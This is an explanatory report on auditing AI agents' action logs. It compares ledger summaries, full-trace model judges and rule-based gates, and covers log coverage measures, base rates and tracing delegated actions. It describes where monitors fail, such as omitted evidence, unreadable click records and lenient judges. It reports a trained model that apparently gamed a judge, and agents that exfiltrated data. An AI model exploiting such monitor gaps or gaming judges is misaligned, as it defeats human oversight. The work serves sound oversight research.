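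The researchers measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen violating run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with a tie counting as half. If two violating runs score 8 and 4, and two compliant runs score 5 and 1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on how high a score must be before the auditor acts, so it is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't the share of verdicts that are correct.

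The ledger's clearest advantage came on SHADE-Arena policies that combine several facts. The table compares a reader with 12 billion parameters (12B) that uses the ledger against two models that reread the whole trace, one also 12B and the other 31B.

| Policy | Ledger, 12B | Full trace, 12B | Full trace, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email to an outside address that the user did not mention | .668 | .668 | .588 |
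| No email to any recipient the user did not mention | .840 | .591 | .630 |
| No address in a spreadsheet that the user did not mention | .637 | .642 | .649 |
| No more than $100 in total payments | .965 | .924 | .986 |
| Average | .777 | .706 | .713 |

Most of the lead comes from the policy on recipients (R2 in the email example). Without it, the ledger would average .757 and the larger model .741. The high scores for the payment policy are also weak evidence that a reader can add up amounts. The agent broke the limit in 28 of the 31 runs in which it had a payment tool, so a reader could score well just by noticing that the agent had paid for something.

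The two models made different kinds of errors when judging recipients. Reading the full trace, the 12B model missed only 6 of the 93 violations but flagged 198 of the 207 compliant runs. In 160 of those false alarms, it gave the verdict "violated" but also the lowest possible suspicion score. The 31B model missed 69 violations. The reader using the ledger missed 20, and in most of the misses that the researchers sampled, it had overlooked addresses that were in the ledger.

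An auditor has to choose a score above which to investigate. When Nagarajan and colleagues set that score to keep false alarms at 10% or less, the ledger method caught 60% of violations of the combined policies, compared with 45% for the 31B model and 6% for the 12B model reading full traces. Policies that forbid a single action were easier, with the 31B model catching 84% of violations and the ledger method 78%, both with false alarms below 2%. The scores also depended on the instructions. When the researchers asked readers only whether the agent had violated the policy, instead of how suspicious the run looked, the ledger's average on the combined policies rose from .777 to .857.

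The ledger saves money only if the company uses it more than once. With the ledger, checking one SHADE-Arena trace against eight policies, one at a time, took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), including those used to write the ledger. Rereading the trace for each policy took 240,000, about five times as many. For a single policy, the ledger took slightly more tokens than rereading. In another test, the researchers put ten policies into one request, and the two methods took about the same number. A company that already knows its policies can therefore check them all in one pass, so the ledger is more useful when new policies keep arriving.

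Nagarajan and colleagues also replaced the ledger's writer with a script that listed each tool call along with any addresses, amounts, account numbers and file names. On τ-bench, where the logs record the arguments of each call, this list gave the best result for policies about a single action, with an AUC of .963 against .938 for the ledger. The comparison favours the script somewhat, because for half of the traces it had call arguments that the ledger's writer never saw. For policies that combine facts, the list scored .496, no better than guessing. The researchers note that the list leaves out the user's messages. That omission can't easily explain the whole result, since one of the two policies only required counting the different orders the agent had changed.

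Fixed rules can handle these combined policies, despite the .496. The script behind that score only prepared the list, and a 12B model gave the verdict. The scripts that produced the correct answers decided the same policies entirely in code, by counting orders and adding amounts. The researchers did not test this code-only approach as a competing method, and it would have scored perfectly by definition. For these policies, a company with complete logs would do better to write the rule as a program.

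Even those scripts needed correcting, and a script that applies a fixed rule repeats its mistakes in every log until somebody compares its results with the traces. The researchers audited their τ-bench labels and found that one script treated JFK as an airport the user had not named, although the user had said "New York". Another counted order numbers in a customer's profile as changes to orders. A third fault matched some tool calls to the wrong results, and fixing it raised the number of runs over the $100 limit from 64 to 79.

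### What a summary leaves out

The ledger did worse than the full trace when the writer left out something that a policy depended on. In 159 runs where agents operated a computer, the reader scored .770 with the ledger and .896 with the full trace. Most of the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs. A reader caught 20 attacks from the full trace but missed them when using a more structured type of ledger. In eight of these, the ledger lacked the evidence, including one where a shortcut secretly copied documents to a hidden folder. In six others, the ledger contained the evidence but the reader missed it.

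Policies about the content of messages were even harder to check. Nagarajan and colleagues tested a ban on sending someone's private information to anyone else, and another on transactions or data sharing that the user had not requested. On these policies, the reader averaged .559 with the ledger and .685 with the full trace, so it was far from reliable even with the full text. With the ledger, it gave the lowest suspicion score to 36 of the 43 runs that disclosed private information. The email in the report's opening example involved this kind of disclosure.

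The telephone-support runs had a different problem. Customers could change their own settings, and the ledgers often recorded a change but not who made it. In 14 compliant runs, the ledger showed that roaming had been switched on or off but not that the customer had done it, and the reader blamed the agent in 12 of them. The 31B model made no such mistakes when reading the full traces.

If a ledger omits a fact, every later check is made without it. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original traces and having a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

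### Using rules to choose what a model reads

Another way to save money is to show the model only some of the actions. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use a set of fixed rules, the "gate", to choose which actions a model judge examines. The rules select single actions, such as certain kinds of shell command, or sequences, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then examines each selected action, along with the preceding part of the trace, and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags a run after one malicious label or three suspicious ones. The researchers designed it to block actions before they happen but tested it by replaying stored traces, so the results are also relevant to checks after the fact.

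A model also wrote the rules. Over five rounds, it looked at harmful runs that the system had missed and harmless ones that it had flagged, then revised both the gate and the judge's instructions. The system kept a revision only if it increased

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (cost / original cost).

The traces came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press an agent to do something unsafe. The final test used 149 runs, 81 unsafe and 68 safe, on tasks not used in tuning.

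| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Model audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned rules select actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules select actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used less than a third of the tokens and halved the false alarms, but missed more unsafe runs. The tuning also changed the judge's instructions, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better rules. The untuned rules sent most actions to the judge and still caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs as the full audit, so the instructions probably mattered a lot.

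The false-alarm rates come from very few runs. A rate of 5.9% is 4 false alarms in 68 safe runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set, the tuned version flagged 8 of 33 safe runs, or 24.2%, twice as many as before tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless runs in that set that were repeatedly labelled "suspicious". An operator installing the system would not know which of the two rates to expect.

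The tuned version missed ten unsafe runs that the full audit caught. In five of them, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions, a software upgrade and a call from Python code, didn't match the gate's keywords. A third, a final report, wasn't covered by any rule. The other two were mouse clicks, which the log recorded by the screen element's number rather than the button's text, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. In the remaining five runs, the judge examined the relevant actions but was too lenient.

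Some of the successes are also doubtful, because the researchers counted a detection whenever Anthropic's own safety filter blocked the judge from processing a trace. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the tuned version caught, 14 were counted only because of such a block. Without them, the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%. In one case the filter was triggered by the word "silently" in the agent's task, and the trace was no longer blocked when the researchers deleted the word. An operator who wants to prevent harm can sensibly treat a block as a warning, but an auditor who has to explain a verdict would still need to read the trace.

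The test was probably also easier than real auditing. The researchers kept only runs on which a rule-based checker and a GPT-4.1 judge agreed about safety. They also left out runs in which the agent had tried something unsafe without completing it. Those unclear cases would take up most of an auditor's time.

### When harmful runs are rare

Of the 63 runs that the tuned version flagged in the test, 59 were unsafe. But more than half of the test runs were unsafe to begin with, and most of what agents do for a company is presumably ordinary work. Suppose the company checks 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful, and the two error rates stay the same:

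- harmful runs flagged: 100 × 0.728 ≈ 73
- harmless runs flagged: 99,900 × 0.059 ≈ 5,894

About one flag in 82 would identify a harmful run. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, she would need about 1,000 hours to find 73 harmful runs, and the check would miss another 27. Auditing every action with the model would find about nine more harmful runs and roughly double the number of false flags. At the 24.2% false-alarm rate from the validation set, she would get about 24,000 false flags.

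The result depends heavily on how common harmful runs are:

| Harmful runs in 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 5,894 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 728 | 5,841 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 7,280 | 5,310 | 58% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to real deployments, and none of the studies above measured it. The answer also depends on the policy, since serious sabotage may be very rare while agents might skip a required confirmation every day. The false-alarm rate could change too, because real logs contain many legitimate actions that look risky, such as an administrator's agent deleting old accounts.

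If 100 runs in 100,000 are harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half of the flags to be real. A test with 68 safe runs cannot show a rate this low, because even if the check raised no false alarms on them, its true rate could still be about 4%. Supporting a claim of 0.07% would take roughly 4,000 safe runs with no false alarms.

With numbers like these, a flag is a reason to look at a run and should not count as a finding against anyone. In the first row, a company that disciplined staff or blamed a supplier based on flags alone would nearly always be wrong. Reviewers can start with the runs where a mistake would do the most harm, and they can clear false flags in groups when the same faulty rule produced them. They should also read some runs that the check passed, though this is a slow way to find what it missed. In the first row, only about one unflagged run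 in 3,500 is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

### Dividing the work

Fixed rules suit policies about approvals, order, deadlines, counts, totals and exact recipients, if the log has the necessary fields. These rules cost almost nothing to run on another million traces. A model can sort through cases where the policy depends on meaning, such as whether an email disclosed too much, but on the evidence so far, a person should confirm any violation that has consequences for someone.

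Many policies contain both kinds of question. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes breaking rules into simple tests and deciding whether code or a model judge should settle each one. If a company must send a customer a clear explanation within three days, code can compare the two dates, and a judge can assess whether the explanation is clear. Language models were unreliable at making this division themselves. Some sent too much to the judge, which is expensive, while others left too much to code and missed violations. The mistakes add up in long rules. If a model assigns each test correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will assign every part of a ten-part rule correctly only about 60% of the time. The people who write a rule should divide it up, which they have to do only once.

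Adding rules can catch more faults, but the new rules can also flag acceptable runs. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a program with eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types and none of two others. Adding a rule about the expected sequence of tools caught all 50 cases where an agent had used the wrong tool, with no false alarms on the clean runs. But the new rule also flagged 27 of 47 other agent runs that the original rules had passed. Agents often have more than one acceptable way to do a task, and a rule that prescribes one sequence of tools will flag the others as violations.

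Where a policy allows it, a fixed rule can also catch a judge's mistakes. During training in *PROBE*, the judge's flags for one policy, which forbade changing data without confirmation, rose from 133 to 302. A fixed rule for the same policy confirmed none of them. Without it, the rise would have looked like progress. The model under training had apparently learned to provoke exchanges that the judge mistook for violations.

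For the company whose agent emailed the wrong information, a program could first find every email that an agent sent after reading the customer table and immediately report those sent without approval. A model could then read the full text of the approved emails and rank them by how much they seem to disclose, and a person would decide on the highest-ranked cases. The first step should be broad, because the model reads only emails that the program has selected. A broad search is easier to accommodate in checks after the fact than in runtime enforcement, because no agent has to wait for the result.

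## How much of what an agent does is recorded and covered by a rule?

The published figures each cover part of this question. OpenAI monitors more than 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents inside the company, according to IT Brief UK, a trade news site. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 leading agent products and found that only 10 provided a detailed trace of the agent's actions.

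Even when nobody is hiding anything, an agent's action may never be logged, a log entry may lack a field that a rule needs, or a complete log may show conduct that no rule covers. If a field is missing, no one can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, and if no rule covers the conduct, there is no verdict. A missing entry is often worse than a missing field, because it can produce a wrong verdict that looks sound.

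### When an entry lacks a field

If we delete the recipient from every email and approval in the earlier seven-event trace, in which an agent emails client A and partner B, the log still shows an approval at event 4 and emails at events 5 and 6. If the approval and both emails concerned A, the agent followed R1 (email only people whom someone has approved) and R2 (email only people whom the user named). If the email at event 6 went to B, the agent broke at least R2. The log is consistent with both possibilities, so R1 and R2 are undecidable. Of the three policies, the company can decide only R3, which requires the agent to close the case after reading a confidential record. R3 doesn't involve recipients, and the log shows that the agent complied.

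Nian and colleagues prove the general result behind the earlier point that one omission can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. A policy is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from the record of every step that could help to decide it, including approvals. The researchers admit that the result isn't deep, and the proof is short. A verdict needs every field the policy depends on, and combining records can't supply a field that all of them lack.

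A rule can be undecidable even when the field it needs appears somewhere in the log. If the log kept the recipients of approvals but not of emails, the result would not apply, yet R1 would still be undecidable. The result also assumes that a policy always needs the same fields. If a complete log shows two emails and no approvals, the agent violated R1 whoever the recipients were. A program that tries every possible value of the missing field would find this violation, while one that stops at the missing field would report "undecidable".

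Nian and colleagues define several measures of how much a record contains:

- Action coverage rate: the number of policy-relevant actions with at least one field in the record, divided by the number that took place.
- Record fidelity: for each action in the record, the share of the fields needed to reconstruct it that the record preserves, averaged over those actions.
- Life-cycle phase coverage: the share of phases that the record lets an auditor identify, where a phase is a stretch of consecutive steps of one kind, such as a retry or an approval.
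- Gap burden: the total length of the unobserved phases, in steps or in time.
- Structural policy decidability rate: the number of policies that the record can decide, divided by the number of policies.

In the trace without recipients, action coverage is 7/7 because every event has an entry. Suppose events 3 to 6 each need four fields (action, time, recipient and outcome) but have only three, and the other entries are complete. Record fidelity is then (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.75) / 7, or about 0.86. Policy decidability is only 1/3, so an operator who reports just the first two figures could truthfully call the log nearly complete even though most of the policies can't be decided from it.

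Gap burden matters because phases differ in length. If a run has ten phases and the record omits one, phase coverage is 0.9 whether the omitted phase had one step or a thousand.

An auditor cannot calculate most of these measures from the log alone, because they depend on what actually happened. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem for phase coverage, which can't by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that systems may have to log the start and end of each phase explicitly. An operator can also compare the log with an independent source. If the mail server shows 1,000 emails from the agent's account and the agent's log contains 940 of them, action coverage for email is 94%, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the agent's file reads were logged. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when each measure meets a threshold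 chosen for the deployment, but they don't say how to set the thresholds.

### When the log lacks an action

If the log includes the recipients but is missing a whole entry, the program still gives a definite answer, because the rules treat an event with no entry as one that did not happen. Without event 6, there is no record of the email to B, and the check reports that the agent complied with R1 and R2. Without event 4, the properly approved email to A looks like a violation. Without event 7, the agent seems to have left the case open.

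One remedy, which predates language-model agents, is to add a third truth value, "unknown". Then "p and q" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and unknown otherwise. "Always p" is false if p is false at any step, and unknown if p is never false but is unknown at some step.

Suppose the approval system stopped logging between events 3 and 5. The program then treats every approval in that period as unknown. R1 becomes unknown for client A and partner B, since a manager might have approved both during the outage. R2 doesn't depend on approvals, so the email to B still violates it. The program can mark approvals as unknown only if the operator knows that the outage happened.

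Two logs can also conflict on whether an action took place. If the agent's log shows an email to B and the mail server's log doesn't, the company needs a rule for deciding whether the email was sent. It might count an email as sent if either log contains it, but an approval as given only if both do. This produces more false alarms and fewer missed violations.

A program can still check part of a policy when the log is incomplete. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) describes a method that checks as much of the policy as the log allows and keeps the rest as a smaller policy to check when more information arrives. Its logic can express real privacy laws such as HIPAA, the US law on health information, but the researchers had not yet implemented the method or tested its speed.

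*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) instead distinguishes two kinds of compliance. A run is strongly compliant if the recorded events alone show that it fits the required process, and conditionally compliant if it fits only on the assumption that certain unlogged events took place. If event 4 is missing, the email to A is conditionally compliant, and the auditor knows to look for evidence that a manager approved it. But the same assumption would make the email to B conditionally compliant too, although nobody approved it. A conditional verdict is therefore useful only if the company limits which events can be assumed missing and then looks for evidence of them elsewhere.

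### Where traces come from

An operator can collect a trace at several points, each with its own blind spots.

| Point of collection | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Requests, model calls, tool calls, results, and which step started which | Steps that the framework doesn't expose, and whatever a tool does after the call |
| Tool gateway | Arguments, output and time of each call, and whether the gateway allowed it | Calls that take another route, and most of the delegation before the call |
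| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The purpose of an action, the contents of encrypted traffic, and work on remote servers |
| Receiving service | The requests it received and what it did with them | Everything before the request, and often whether an agent made it |

An agent framework is the software that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attach a recorder to nine frameworks to compare them on benchmarks. An adapter for each framework translates its events into "spans". A span records one operation, with its start, end and status, and a link to the operation that started it. To record an agent built on any other framework, someone must first write an adapter for it.

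As Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The spans might show that an agent read a customer record and then sent an email in the same run, but not whether any of the record ended up in the email. Wang and colleagues describe the trace as both a chronological record and a causal account, but the second description is too strong if "causal" includes the flow of information.

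What a recorder should save depends on the questions an auditor will ask. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) saves the user's original request separately from the prompt the model received, so that a later check can detect whether something altered the instruction on the way. A real company's email log doesn't include correct answers, but *AgentAudit* can save them too, only because its agents work in simulated environments.

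A tool gateway, such as Aegis (described earlier), is a program between the agent and its tools. It works for agents built on different frameworks and keeps the full arguments of each call, but it identifies only the immediate caller and the session. It also records what the agent requested, which may leave out much of what followed. For example, an agent can use one permitted call to start a script that changes hundreds of files. The operating system could record those changes, but it can usually record an email only as an encrypted connection to a mail provider, with no readable recipient.

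The service that receives an agent's request has the best evidence of what the service did in response, such as delivering a message or paying an invoice, but it may not be able to tell that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 products published stable identifiers and address ranges that a website could use to verify them. Six used identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser, along with home or local network addresses.

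Combining the logs fills many of these gaps if the logs share a run identifier. Without one, an auditor has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several agents use the same account.

### Agents outside the company's records

Suppose an employee installs an unapproved browser agent and lets it work in the customer database through her account. She may see it as just another browser and not try to hide it. The company's agent log won't record the run. The database will record the queries under her name, and if the agent imitates Chrome, its web traffic will look like hers too. So the company can't use its agent logs to estimate how common this is. It would have to search for installed programs or payments to agent vendors.

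An agent on an employee's personal machine can leave a good trace that the company doesn't have. The framework may save every tool call to the employee's disk, where the record stays until she deletes it to free up space. Even OpenAI has difficulty monitoring agents that run this way. According to IT Brief UK, the traffic OpenAI doesn't monitor comes mainly from custom or local setups.

When an agent's work crosses company boundaries, the evidence is split between organisations. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent's output going into a ticketing system that strips out the information about the run, or of several vendors each holding part of the trace. Staufer and colleagues describe a related split within a single product, where HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of the agents that businesses build on its platform, and those businesses cannot inspect the underlying model. *Security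 and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, notes that a supervisor may see only the final output while another organisation controls the logs she needs.

For simple rules, the organisations don't have to exchange whole logs. To check R1, the mail provider could supply recipients and sending times, and the company could compare them with its list of approvals, without either sharing the text of a message. Rules about content or combined totals require more sharing. Nian and colleagues leave open how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

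### What the measurements cover

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues checked the security of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, using Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them classed as critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the language model without validating it.

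The researchers present this as a proxy for poor auditability because they consider a system with such faults unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The link is loose, since a tool can execute a dangerous command and still log it perfectly, and good security doesn't guarantee that a tool keeps a log. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a later version, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the other projects may not have the same rate of false positives. Some of the same researchers built Agent Audit, and the six projects include research software such as MLAgentBench, a benchmark. None of this shows how many of an agent's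 actions its log contains.

In the AI Agent Index, 10 of the 30 products had detailed action traces, and another 6 showed a summary of the agent's reasoning without detailed tool calls. For many business products, the public documents didn't make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. The index also covers usage monitoring, which 12 of the 30 products either didn't offer or limited to a notice when the user reached a limit.

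These numbers describe what the products showed at the end of 2025, and developers may keep fuller logs internally. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. Even if customers can watch an agent's steps on a screen, they might not be able to store or search them.

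OpenAI reports a much higher figure, more than 99.9% of traffic, but this covers its own coding agents, not its customers' agents. The monitor is an AI model that receives the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Because the figure is a share of traffic, it doesn't show how many effects outside the conversation the record captures. If traffic were spread evenly over a million runs, up to 1,000 of them would go unmonitored. Custom and local setups may also carry different risks from the rest, so violations may be more or less common in them.

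### Conduct without a rule

In the seven-event trace, the agent could have pasted the confidential record into its approved email to client A and still complied with all three rules, because none of them concerns the content of a message. Policy decidability doesn't measure this gap, since it counts only policies that someone has written. An operator with no policies scores a perfect 1 under Nian and colleagues' definition.

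An auditor can look for gaps by listing the kinds of event that no rule mentions. Here that list contains blocked emails, so an agent could make 500 blocked attempts without breaking a rule. The list misses events that the rules cover only partly, such as sent emails, which two rules mention but only to restrict the recipients.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that an organisation cannot meaningfully measure compliance until it has defined what an agent may do and when its behaviour becomes harmful. They want the definition to include discriminatory outcomes, manipulation and unsafe recommendations as well as security breaches. That would close some gaps, but it would also add many policies that a program can't check from a list of actions. For example, a lender could check each approval against fixed rules, but it would still need to compare thousands of applicants to discover that its agent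 treats poorer customers unfairly.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, an opinion piece by Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), answers the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. It argues that relying on restrictions alone assumes someone can predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. This is a good argument for keeping traces but a weaker one for rule-based checks, because whoever writes the rules also has to anticipate a failure or learn of it from a complaint or a manual review. Once the failure is known, an auditor can write the missing rule and run it on old traces, but only if the company has kept them and they contain the fields the rule needs.

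### Why companies do not record everything

One reason not to record everything an agent does is cost. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients, obtain credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that if the bank recorded every model call, reasoning step and tool call, retaining and processing the data would be impractical. They give no figures for the cost of logging, but much of it probably comes from having models read the logs, since text is cheap to store.

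They recommend recording more where an agent can do more harm, so an agent that summarises meeting notes would be recorded less than one that checks loan applications. They also point to cybersecurity, where companies sometimes record only one network packet in a thousand. Sampling single events this way would make it almost impossible to check whether actions happened in the required order. If the log kept each event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance of it containing both an email and its approval would be one in a million. An operator should sample whole runs instead. Recording one run in 1,000 would be enough to estimate how often agents break common rules, but if someone complained about a particular email, there would be a 99.9% chance that the log had no record of it.

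Privacy is a harder problem, because the details that make a log useful are often the sensitive ones. A full trace of the seven events includes a copy of the confidential record, which the original database's access controls may not protect. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because someone must be able to audit a medical agent to hold it to account, but the audit trail may contain intimate patient information. Other people with access to the logs could also use them for surveillance.

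Data-protection principles also call for collecting little data and deleting it early. This can conflict with auditing, as the erasure rule of Kahani and colleagues, described earlier, shows. To check that an agent never disclosed a customer's identifier after she asked for deletion, the auditor needs some way to recognise that identifier, so the log has to retain something about her.

One answer is to replace each email address with a code calculated from the address and a secret key. The same address always gives the same code, so a program can check whether R1 was followed by comparing the codes of the approved and actual recipients. For R2, the system must also work out whom the user meant by the names in the request and convert those names to codes. Codes don't show whether an address belongs to an outside company unless the log records this separately, and they don't help with the content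 of a message. Anyone with the key can still link a code to a known address, so the log remains sensitive.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest several other measures:

- Layered trails separate basic facts about an action from its content, with stricter access to the content.
- Selective disclosure gives each reviewer only the entries or fields that she needs. Cryptographic checks can let her confirm that nobody has altered them.
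- Tiered retention deletes routine data sooner than evidence that a regulator or a court may need.

They propose judging such designs by whether developers, operators, regulators, affected users and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask, without seeing irrelevant personal information. Nian and colleagues favour similar measures but acknowledge they haven't established which ones preserve enough detail for an audit.

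OpenAI limits human access to the data but not what the monitor receives. According to IT Brief UK, human reviewers see only interactions that appear problematic. This protects employees from having their work routinely read, but if OpenAI makes no exceptions, nobody can check a random sample of unflagged runs for problems the monitor missed.

Tiered retention has a similar drawback, since an operator must decide what is routine before knowing what will matter. Suppose the operator keeps recipients, approvals and times for two years but deletes the text of emails after 30 days. The operator can still check last year's runs against a new rule about recipients, but not against a new rule about disclosure. If a complaint arrives 40 days after an email was sent, the auditor may be able to prove that a manager approved the email but not what it said.

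## Can a recorded action be traced to whoever was behind it?

A recorded action can usually be traced only part of the way to whoever was behind it. According to Nian and colleagues, systems that check actions at runtime often record who or what directly carried out an action more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. Finding the mistake that led to a bad result is harder still. In tests published in October 2026, the best methods identified the step with the mistake in about half of the shorter failed runs and 30% to 40% of the longer ones.

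Attribution involves four questions, and a log can answer one of them and leave the others open:

- Which agent instance acted? An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own session and instructions.
- Which component or earlier step caused the action?
- On whose authority did the agent act?
- Which organisation ran it?

### One email in four logs

Suppose Priya, an account manager, asks her company's assistant, agent A, to email a client a summary of its account. Agent A delegates the task to agent B, which a software supplier runs. Agent B chooses a mail skill, a ready-made add-on from a third company. The skill sends the email by logging in as Tom, a colleague of Priya's whose password several of the company's tools share. The email contains another client's figures.

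| Log | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company's agent log | Priya's request, and A handing the task to B | What B did with the task |
| Supplier's log | A task from the company's account, and B's call to the skill | Priya and agent A |
| Skill publisher's log | A request from the supplier, and a login as Tom | Which agent made the request, and for whom |
| Mail server's log | An email from Tom's account | That any agent was involved |

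An auditor who starts with the mail server will suspect Tom, even though he may have been on holiday. The supplier's log identifies the run of B that called the skill, but it doesn't show whether Priya had authorised anyone to use Tom's account. The company's log shows her request but not who ran the skill. None of the four logs shows how the other client's figures got into the email.

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how much of the chain behind an action a record preserves. Each action's true chain runs from whatever carried it out back to the person who asked for it. The auditor follows the chain from the same end and stops at the first missing link.

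- Attribution completeness is the number of relevant actions whose whole chain the auditor can recover, divided by the number of relevant actions.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of links that the auditor recovers per action.

Suppose the auditor has both the company's log and the supplier's log, but the company's agents sent B dozens of tasks in the same minute. The auditor can't tell which of B's runs belongs to Priya's request.

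| Action | True chain | Recovered chain |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the client's account | A, Priya | A, Priya |
| A hands the task to B | A, Priya | A, Priya |
| B looks up the client's address | B, A, Priya | B |
| The skill sends the email | Skill, B, A, Priya | Skill, B |

Attribution completeness is 2/4, or 0.5. Chain depth is (2 + 2 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.75, compared with a true average of 2.75. If both logs had stored the same run identifier, the auditor could recover all four chains, and completeness would be 1.

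The score counts every action equally, although the two complete chains here belong to the steps that matter least. If A had also read 97 other records, all with complete chains, completeness would rise to 99/101, or 0.98, but the email would be no easier to trace. Computing the score also requires knowing what actually happened, as do most of the coverage measures described earlier.

A chain can also be too simple, because an action may depend on inputs from different places. The email depended on both A's summary and the address that B looked up. For such cases, Nian and colleagues use a network instead, in which a link means that one component's output influenced another's action.

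### Identifiers, signed permissions and shared run numbers

The company could improve its records immediately by giving each tool its own account instead of Tom's password. The mail server would then at least record that a tool had sent the email.

Agent identifiers, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, would show which agent was using the tool. The supplier gives each run of B an identifier, B attaches it to every request, and the services that receive the requests store it. An auditor who finds the identifier in the mail server's log can look it up in a register to find the run and its operator. For this to work, the skill has to pass the identifier on. The identifier also needs a signature or similar proof, because any program could otherwise identify itself as B. A few products already publish stable identifiers, but a product's identifier alone doesn't show which customer's run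 made a request.

Showing authority requires a different kind of record. South and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper for *delegation tokens*, which Nian and colleagues describe as signed tokens with machine-readable policies. For Priya's request, such a scheme could work as follows:

1. Priya logs in, and the company's identity service gives A a token that permits one email to this client, on her behalf, before 5 p.m. The service signs the token, so anyone can detect a later change to it.
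2. A asks the service for a token for B, with limits at least as tight, that names A as the agent handing over the task.
3. B passes its token to the skill, which presents it to the mail server instead of Tom's password.
4. The mail server checks the signature, the time and the recipient, sends the email, and stores the token with its log entry.

An auditor could then trace the permission from the mail server's log back to Priya. Nian and colleagues point out that these tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run. The token in this example limits the recipient and the number of emails but not their content, so it would have permitted the email with the wrong figures.

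South and colleagues' agent-specific tokens are a proposal, but some of the technology already exists. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a standard for exchanging one access token for another. A token under this standard can name the program now acting and, nested inside, the programs that acted before it. The earlier names can help an auditor, but they are for information only, so a service should not use them to decide whether to allow a request.

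A trace identifier connects the logs of different systems. At the start of the run, A creates the identifier, a random number, and sends it with each request. B and the skill copy it into their own logs, along with the number of the step that called them, so the auditor can later join the entries. Web services already do this to follow a request between servers, and the World Wide Web Consortium has a standard for it called Trace Context. The identifier doesn't prove who anyone is, and the method fails if one company in the chain drops the identifier or deletes its log.

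Tracing is also harder when an agent chooses skills during a run, because their publishers may change them afterwards. If the mail skill's publisher released an update the next day, an auditor might not be inspecting the code that sent the email. Nian and colleagues suggest recording a skill's signature, version and scope of permissions, but leave open what the minimum record should be.

Companies may also have reasons not to fix these gaps. An opinion piece that Observer published in August 2026 describes a hypothetical case in which one agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription and a pharmacy's agent dispenses the wrong medicine. Each company has at best a log of its own part, and none records what passed between them. The piece argues that a record of the handover would also show who was to blame, so each company has an incentive not to create one. It predicts that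 large buyers will press for such records before regulators do. Priya's example shows the same incentive, since the supplier may be better off if nobody can establish what A sent to B.

### Why order in a log does not show cause

Suppose the auditor now has all four logs and has joined them perfectly. They show that A read two clients' accounts, A wrote a summary, B drafted the email and the skill sent it. A may have mixed up the accounts, B may have copied figures from an earlier task, or the skill's template may have kept text from its previous message. The order of events is the same in all three cases, so the auditor can't use it to tell which one happened.

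Knowing which step used which information narrows the search for the source of an error but doesn't always identify it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents looking for the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. One step ran code that correctly found Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, so the final answer was wrong even though the code output it depended on was correct.

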